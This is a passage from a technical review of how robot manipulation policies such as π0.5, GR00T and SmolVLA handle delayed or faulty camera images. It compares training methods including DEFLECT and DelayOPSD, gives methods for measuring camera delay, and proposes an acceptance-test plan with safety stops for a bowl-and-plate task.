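1. A frozen copy of the policy predicts one chunk from the image at step t and another from the image a few steps later.
2. The policy in training receives only its normal input, with the older image.
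3. It learns to favour the chunk from the later image over the chunk from the older one.
4. It also continues to learn the demonstrator's recorded actions, which keeps its movements sensible.

The robot runs the resulting policy as before. The table shows success rates in per cent for GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, with 2,000 trials per delay. "More ordinary training" leaves out step 3, and "Copying the later chunk" treats that chunk as a correct answer instead of a preference.

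| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 92.3 | 84.9 | 69.3 | 50.4 |
| More ordinary training | 91.7 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| Copying the later chunk | 95.2 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 65.8 |
| DEFLECT | 93.6 | 91.1 | 85.3 | 73.1 |

At a delay of four steps, DEFLECT gains 22.7 points over plain asynchronous execution. Just over half of that gain comes from additional ordinary training, and the preference step adds the other 11 points. The gain also depends on the starting policy. With a π0.5 policy already trained with VLASH, DEFLECT raised success by only 1.4 points at the same delay.

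On a physical robot, π0.5 had to place a cup on a moving conveyor belt and retrieve it. Over 30 trials per method, it succeeded 76.7% of the time with plain asynchronous execution, 86.7% with VLASH and 96.7% with DEFLECT.

In an independent test, *DelayOPSD* rebuilt DEFLECT from its description and found almost no benefit for SmolVLA, which averaged 77.2% with DEFLECT and 77.0% without it. At delays of one to four steps, unmodified SmolVLA averaged 80.7% in this test, compared with 49.8% in DEFLECT's own tests, so there was less lost performance to recover. The rebuilt version may also have missed something in the original.

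### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

*DelayOPSD* argues that policies should not learn to handle delay from demonstrations. It also uses a frozen copy of the policy as a teacher, which receives the image from the moment of execution. The student, which is the policy being trained, receives the earlier image and the committed actions, and learns to match the teacher. The main difference from DEFLECT is that the teacher and student both work from recordings of the robot running with a delay, including its failures.

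To test whether the recordings matter, the study changed only the source of the images and kept the teacher and the amount of training the same. These are success rates on LIBERO with a delay of ten steps, or half a second.

| Source of the training images | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.4 | 86.6 |
| Demonstrations | 70.2 | 90.3 |
| The policy running without delay | 75.5 | not given here |
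| The policy running with delay | 78.7 | 95.9 |
| For comparison, unmodified policy without delay | 83.4 | 97.6 |

The reason is that, on demonstrations, the policy predicts nearly the same actions from the earlier image as from the later one, with a squared difference of 0.005 for SmolVLA. The policy has already learned to reproduce those recordings, so the student has almost nothing to learn from the teacher. On the policy's own delayed runs, the difference is 0.047 in successful trials and 0.372 in failed ones, and the figure for failed trials is over 70 times as large as the one for demonstrations.

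Suppose the robot's fingers knock the bowl during a grasp while the camera images are delayed. The student gets the earlier image, in which the bowl is still in its old place, so it would continue as planned. The teacher would correct the movement because it gets the later image, which shows the bowl displaced. Demonstrations contain few such moments because the demonstrator rarely knocks the bowl. The student's image still won't show the knock, but the student can learn which movements tend to work when the next few actions are likely to cause one.

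Demonstrations can still be useful for this purpose. With this teacher, they raised π0.5's success by almost 4 points, and training-time RTC, which also learns only from demonstrations, brought SmolVLA to 75.1%. Training SmolVLA only on failed runs lowered its success to 66.3%. The best mixture kept the successes but dropped failures in scenes that the policy couldn't solve even without a delay, because the teacher didn't help in those scenes.

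The training probably helps mostly by keeping the policy from getting into bad states, rather than by helping it recover from them. In simulator trials restarted from states where a delayed run had gone wrong, in scenes the policy could normally solve, the original policy completed 6.8% of trials with the delay and the trained one 8.4%. Without a delay, the original policy completed only 10.4%.

On a physical arm, each method had 100 trials of opening a drawer, moving a ball and closing the drawer. With a half-second delay, π0.5 succeeded in 46% of trials before this training and 62% after it, a gain of 16 points (95% interval: 2 to 30). Keeping the arm still during each computation gave 59%, but successful trials then took 41 seconds instead of 30. Training for the physical arm also included extra practice on demonstrations of the same two tasks. No control had only that practice, so it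 may account for part of the gain, as more ordinary training did for DEFLECT.

This approach requires collecting delayed runs. The simulated version used 17,600 runs across eleven delays, and the physical version used 100 at a single delay.

### Fresh images beside older features

Another approach splits the policy in two. A large vision-language model interprets the scene a few times a second and stores the resulting features, while a small action network uses the latest features for every prediction. The robot no longer waits for the large model, but the action network has to work with features from an earlier moment.

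In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, the large model receives images only from the third-person camera, and the action network receives current images from both cameras. The next table shows the success rate on LIBERO as the large model updates less often. The rows differ in the maximum age of the large model's features during training. Forty steps is two seconds.

| Oldest features in training | Always current | 5 per second | 2.5 per second | 1 per second | 1 every 2 seconds |
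|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 81.8 | 63.0 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 steps | 79.5 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| 40 steps | 85.2 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| 80 steps | 81.0 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.5 |

The first row is relevant to late cameras because it shows that current images don't protect a policy that has never learned to discount old inputs. The action network had current images from both cameras, which should have been enough to find the bowl, but it failed in 98% of trials because its other input was old. Training with features up to two seconds old recovered almost all of the lost performance.

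The split policy also handles sudden changes better than a comparable undivided policy. When the simulator moved the target 5 centimetres just before the grasp, the split policy succeeded in 51.5% of trials and the undivided policy in 9.5%.

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* uses a similar split, but its action network doesn't receive the age of the features as an input. Instead, it is trained on features of random ages so that it can handle delays. With a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, DASH succeeded in 69.5% of 250 simulated trials, compared with 63.6% for a version that waited for the full model, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of a current image is clearer, because the success rate was 55.0% when the action network had no image encoder of its own.

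On a humanoid robot, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 trials, while the waiting version succeeded in 16. The paper attributes the gap mainly to another difference between the two versions, which is how they lined up successive action chunks.

Yan and colleagues split existing models and give the action network no current image. In their simulated tests with UniVLA (a different model from the UniVLA in the LIBERO-Occ tests), the action network receives only stored features and the robot's last few actions. The success rates are for the LIBERO-Long suite.

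| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full model, without old features | 92.0% |
| Old features, no other change | 85.2% |
| Old features and recent actions | 86.4% |
| Old features, with delay in training | 89.0% |
| Old features, with both | 91.2% |

Again, most of the benefit comes from training on old features. Recent actions help because they show how far the robot has progressed since the features were computed. On two physical robots, the split version succeeded in 93% of 60 trials, compared with 78% for the original. Yan and colleagues warn that very old features could still mislead the robot if the scene changes quickly.

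### One late camera is a different problem

In all these tests, the delay affects either the whole observation or the stored features, never the images from one camera alone. With a single late camera, the methods would probably differ in how much they help:

- Both forms of RTC make a new chunk continue smoothly from the last one. They don't correct a wrong estimate of the bowl's position, and could make a mistaken movement smoother.
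- VLASH supplies a better estimate of the gripper's position, which may help when a late third-person image shows the gripper too far back. A late wrist image puts the bowl in the wrong place relative to the fingers, and VLASH was never trained with two views that disagree.
- A2C2 depends on its newest images. If one of them comes from the late camera, the correction network receives the same false evidence as the large model.
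- DEFLECT and DelayOPSD train the policy on observations in which everything is equally old, so it has no reason to learn to trust one view more than the other.

The split designs come closer, since they mix old and new information. But in *Asynchronous Robot Policies* and DASH, the old features accompany a current image from the same camera, so the policy never has to manage without a current view. Yan and colleagues' action network receives no current image, so it can't learn to weigh a current view against a late one. Training for one fault can also fail to protect against a related one. In Suh and colleagues' work, GR00T learned to cope with black images from the wrist camera but still failed every trial in which that camera's image was frozen.

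DelayOPSD would be fairly easy to adapt to delays in a single camera. The tester would run the policy with one camera delayed by a random amount and record the images it would have received without the delay. The teacher would get current images from both cameras, while the student would get one current image and one late image. Each camera should be late in some runs. Two versions of the policy should be trained, only one of which gets the age of each image as an extra input. The test should include a frozen camera and delays longer than those in training.

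### Checks that need no retraining

Some measures change only the software around the policy. In a still scene, synchronous execution is enough if slower work is acceptable.

If the robot keeps moving, the software should always use the newest image. In DASH, each process empties its message queue and keeps only the latest message, so a slow computation doesn't leave the policy working through a backlog. The robot also skips the actions in each chunk whose time has already passed because of the delay. Because computing time varies, DASH measures the actual interval between chunks, carries fractions of a control step forward, and interpolates between neighbouring actions. Rounding each interval up would run the actions too fast.

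A fixed delay is simpler. *DelayOPSD* set it at half a second in its physical tests, longer than the computation usually took, so that each chunk took effect at a predictable time. With RTC, 30 of 4,117 chunks arrived too late, and the robot continued with the old chunk until the new one arrived.

None of these measures detects a late camera, which requires capture times from a shared clock. The following procedure is a proposal, and none of the studies in this section tests it:

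1. Before each prediction, calculate the age of each camera's newest image and the difference between their capture times.
2. If the difference is too large, replace the current image with a stored one from the same moment as the late image. Use the joint readings from that moment too.
3. Count the delay from the capture time, and skip every action that has been overtaken since then.
4. If the matched images are too old, slow the arm or hold it still until newer ones arrive.
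5. If no newer image arrives within a set time, end the task and report a camera fault.

Step 2 discards good information, but it turns two conflicting views into one consistent late observation, which is the problem asynchronous methods address. If a camera is 200 milliseconds late and computing takes another 200 milliseconds, the total delay is eight steps at 20 steps a second. In *DelayOPSD*, π0.5 succeeded in 90.9% of trials at that delay without extra training and 97.2% with it. Its average success rate with one out-of-date camera in *LIBERO-VPro* was about 20%. That average includes frozen and replayed images, so it isn't directly comparable with the *DelayOPSD* results, but the gap is large enough to make matching worth testing.

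The age limit in step 4 should depend on speed:

maximum age = acceptable position error / speed of the gripper

If a grasp tolerates an error of 1 centimetre, the delay can be at most 50 milliseconds when the gripper moves at 20 centimetres a second, or 200 milliseconds at 5 centimetres a second. Computing time counts towards this limit unless the policy can compensate for it. A moving object needs a stricter limit, based on the speed at which the gripper and the object approach each other.

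## Checking the results on a physical robot

Few studies have disturbed a robot foundation model's cameras on a physical robot, and most used only ten trials per condition. They confirm that losing one camera can make a policy fail, but their results differ on which camera matters. Without its third-person view, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 20 trials in *LIBERO-VPro* but in 9 of 10 in tests by Suh and colleagues. Anyone using a policy therefore has to test it on their own robot, starting with the real delay of each camera.

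### Measuring camera delay

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) describes a method that needs only a computer screen. The screen shows a QR code containing the current time, and the robot's camera films it. When an image arrives, the software reads the code in the picture and calculates

camera delay = time of arrival − time in the QR code − delay of the screen

*DexUMI* (2025) uses the same method to measure the delay of an iPhone and another camera, then subtracts that delay from each image's arrival time to estimate its capture time. This works only while the delay stays constant. If a busy connection delays images further, the estimated capture times will be wrong but still look normal.

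The camera's own timestamps can reveal such a change, but they need correcting because a camera may stamp an image some time after taking it. *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this offset by filming a strip of lights driven by the computer's clock, while *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a time code on a screen. Both used RealSense cameras, which are common in robotics. The table shows their results in milliseconds.

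| Delay | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From taking the image to the camera's timestamp | 17.7 | 55 |
| From the timestamp to arrival at the computer | 32.8 | 33 |
| Joint readings | 26.4 | 50 |
| From command to movement | 15.3 | 150 |
| Computing an action chunk with π0.5 | 61.6 | not listed |

According to their timestamps, images in both systems were 33 milliseconds old on arrival, but they were actually about 51 milliseconds old in one system and 88 in the other. A published delay for a similar camera is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the delay of the robot's own camera.

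Both teams measured the other robot delays by moving the arm back and forth in a regular wave and comparing the timing of the commands, the joint readings and the visible movement. Yang and colleagues estimate that this method is accurate to about 5 milliseconds. They then pair each image with the joint reading from the same moment, so that the policy doesn't receive an old image with a newer arm position.

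*STDArm* (2025) estimates the total delay by trial and error. The robot tries to hold a marker still while its base moves, and the software tests different delay values to find the one at which the marker moves least. This is quicker, but it can't show which component causes the delay.

A few tens of milliseconds of extra delay can make a robot perform worse. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small policy ran smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds of computing time. When the researchers raised the computing time to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performance fell substantially. Larger policies that execute action chunks may respond differently.

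### Dropped frames and differences between cameras

At 30 frames a second, consecutive images should be 33 milliseconds apart. A gap of 67 milliseconds means one frame is missing, and a gap of 100 means two are. The tester should record these gaps for at least half an hour with the policy running on its usual computer, because a camera that works well alone may drop frames when the computer is busy.

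Hugging Face provides a camera function that only returns a frame the program hasn't used before. If no new frame arrives in time, it reports a timeout instead of silently reusing the last image. The documentation attributes timeouts to a low frame rate, a heavy processing load or a disconnected camera. The function wouldn't detect an old picture that the camera sends as a new frame, so the software should also check for identical images.

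The difference in age between two views is the difference between their corrected capture times. The tester should report the largest difference as well as the median, since a brief lag during the grasp may make a trial fail.

### The 200 trials in *LIBERO-VPro*

*LIBERO-VPro* tested π0.5 and LaWAM on a Franka Research 3 arm with a third-person camera and a wrist camera. In the pick-and-place task, the robot had to grasp, carry and place an object. The move task had fewer stages. In one example, the robot had to move a white box from the left side to the right. All the camera disturbances affected the third-person view. The table shows successes in ten trials.

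| Task | Model | Normal | View black | Target hidden from view | Same-position distractor | View delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | π0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick-and-place | LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Move | π0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move | LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the third-person view blacked out, LaWAM failed every trial, much as it did in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 24%. That is worse than in simulation, where it succeeded in 43% of trials without that view. However, the physical tasks were different, and the simulated figure averages several ways of removing the view.

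When the third-person view was delayed by one replanning cycle, π0.5 fell from ten successes to two on pick-and-place but still succeeded in all ten trials of the move task. It failed the move task almost every time that view was black, so it needed the view, and the delayed image must have been good enough for this task.

A possible reason is that a box standing still looks the same in a slightly old image. Once the robot picks up an object, both the gripper and the object move, and an old third-person image shows both in the wrong place. Pick-and-place also requires more precision at the end. This explanation would agree with the simulated tests by Suh and colleagues, in which π0.5 relied more on the third-person camera while carrying an object.

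LaWAM's results provide little support for an effect of task structure, since it succeeded in three delayed trials on one task and four on the other. Its drop from eight successes to four on the move task could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17 with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The drop from ten to two for π0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Ten trials can therefore reveal a collapse in success rate but not a moderate drop, so the delay may have made π0.5 somewhat less reliable on the move task despite its perfect score. The two tasks also differed in length, movement and required precision, so the results can't show which feature of a task makes delay harmful.

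In its tests on the physical robot, *LIBERO-VPro* didn't disturb the wrist camera or mask the gripper or the contact region, although these changes were among the most harmful in simulation.

### Wrist-camera faults on a second robot

Suh and colleagues partly fill this gap. They trained two versions of π0.5, one with joint readings and one without, on 100 demonstrations of a WidowX arm placing a block in a bowl. They tested each version in ten trials with clean images and ten with each of four camera faults, each lasting the whole trial. The version with joint readings succeeded in all ten clean trials, nine with the third-person view black and five with that view frozen. It failed every trial with the wrist camera black or frozen.

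The wrist-camera results agree with simulation, but they come from trials with a frozen image. None of these physical trials tested a wrist camera whose images arrive late but keep updating, which is probably the more common fault on a busy robot.

Joint readings may explain why the third-person results differ so much from those in *LIBERO-VPro*. The version that Suh and colleagues trained without joint readings failed all ten trials when the third-person view was blacked out, as π0.5 did on pick-and-place in *LIBERO-VPro*. *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't state whether the policies it tested on physical robots received joint readings. The robots and tasks also differ, so the explanation needs a direct test.

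Counting only successes also missed some unsafe behaviour. In two of the nine successes with a black third-person view, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. With the wrist camera black, the policy failed whether or not it had joint readings. However, the arm typically came within 0.4 degrees of a joint's configured limit without the readings, compared with about 10 degrees with them. Any similar test needs safeguards like those used by Suh and colleagues, who limited the size of each command, kept the joints one degree inside the manufacturer's limits and set a timeout of 130 seconds.

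### Blocked grasps, partial occlusion and dirty lenses

The closest evidence from a physical robot on hidden contact regions comes from *FingerViP* (2026), which studies a robot hand with cameras in its fingertips. When the hand had only a wrist camera, its thumb could block the view during a grasp, and the grasp became unstable. Adding a third-person camera helped the robot open a cabinet door wide enough, but its grasp on the object inside remained unstable. This supports the idea that a policy needs to see the point of contact. However, the explanation comes from analysing failures, and the researchers didn't deliberately hide the contact region.

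A tester could mask the gripper on a physical robot with the same code as in simulation. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests lighting this way, darkening the camera images in software both in simulation and on the robot while leaving the real lighting unchanged. It runs 20 physical trials per task in each condition. Because the disturbance is the same in both settings, it can't explain any difference between their results.

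Partly hiding the target with a real object can considerably lower a robot's success rate. In *Mind-VLA* (2026), an occluder blocked about 25% of the target for an xArm 6 robot with two cameras. The success rate of the Mind-VLA model, which learns the geometry of the object named in the instruction, fell from 67% to 54%. A comparison model that learned the geometry of the whole scene fell from 57% to 28%. The target masks in *LIBERO-VPro* lowered its models' scores by only 4 to 12 points on average, although many of them hid more of the object. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because *Mind-VLA* counts any contact between the arm and the occluder as a failure.

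For dirty lenses, the main evidence is still the StableVLA tests with oil and a plastic cover.

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) is a better example of how to run physical trials. Its experiments used mirrors around a Franka arm, so the cameras could show an object in two places. Each of four tasks used five fixed layouts, with two trials per layout in every condition. π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's fell from 60% to 30% and 10%, respectively. With 40 trials per condition and the same layouts throughout, these results are more reliable than those from ten trials, at least when averaged over the four tasks.

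### An acceptance plan for the bowl-and-plate task

The following plan is for a robot that must put a bowl on a plate. Its thresholds are examples, so a team should set its own before testing, based on how serious a failure would be.

The tester marks 50 positions for the bowl and uses the same 50 in every condition. The model version, instruction, cameras and time limit stay fixed. The tester mixes the order of the conditions so that a change in daylight or a warming motor doesn't affect only one condition. A trial succeeds if the bowl rests on the plate within 60 seconds and the robot hasn't dropped it or hit anything else.

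| Condition | Trials | Minimum successes | 95% interval at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 50 | 46 | 81% to 97% |
| Third-person images delayed to 120 ms old | 50 | 46 | 81% to 97% |
| Wrist images delayed to 120 ms old | 50 | 46 | 81% to 97% |
| A box hides half the bowl from the third-person camera | 50 | 42 | 71% to 92% |
| A smeared film covers the wrist lens | 50 | 42 | 71% to 92% |
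| The bowl stands 15 cm away, with a cup in its old place | 50 | 42 | 71% to 92% |
| Software masks the gripper in the wrist view | 50 | none, diagnostic only | |

The first three minimums keep the lower end of the interval above 80%. Ten trials cannot meet that standard, even if all succeed. With 50 trials, a policy with a true success rate of 97% passes one of these conditions about 98% of the time, and a policy at 80% passes about 2% of the time, but a policy at 90% passes only 43% of the time. If 90% is good enough, the team could run 200 trials and require 172 successes, and a 90% policy would then pass about 97% of the time. At two minutes per trial, including table resets, the 350 trials in the plan take about 12 hours.

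The plan bases the limit on frame age on the slower example from the previous section, which allows an error of 1 centimetre and a gripper speed of at most 5 centimetres a second near the bowl and plate. The total delay can therefore be up to 200 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues measured delays of 62 milliseconds for computing and 15 for the arm's response, which leaves about 120 milliseconds for the age of the image when the computation starts. Sending data between computers would reduce this further.

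In normal use, the newest image would be between 51 and 84 milliseconds old. One dropped frame raises the maximum to 117 milliseconds, which is still within the limit, but two raise it to 151 milliseconds, which exceeds it. Because no image is less than 51 milliseconds old, the limit also keeps the two views within about 70 milliseconds of each other.

If either camera exceeds the limit or repeats an identical image, the robot should respond as follows:

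1. It stops executing the current action chunk and holds still, without opening or closing the gripper.
2. If both cameras deliver recent images within one second, the policy predicts a new chunk from them and the robot continues.
3. Otherwise, the robot ends the task, reports which camera failed and waits for a person.

The tester should check this response separately with 60 short tests. These cover a frozen image, a half-second delay and an unplugged cable, with ten tests of each fault on each camera. In half of the tests, the robot should already be holding the bowl. Each time the limit is crossed, the arm must stop within 300 milliseconds. Even if the arm passes all 60 tests, its true failure rate could still be 6%, so the robot still needs an independent emergency stop.

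A new camera, driver or computer can change the delays. After any such change, the team should measure them again and repeat the stop tests and the first three conditions.
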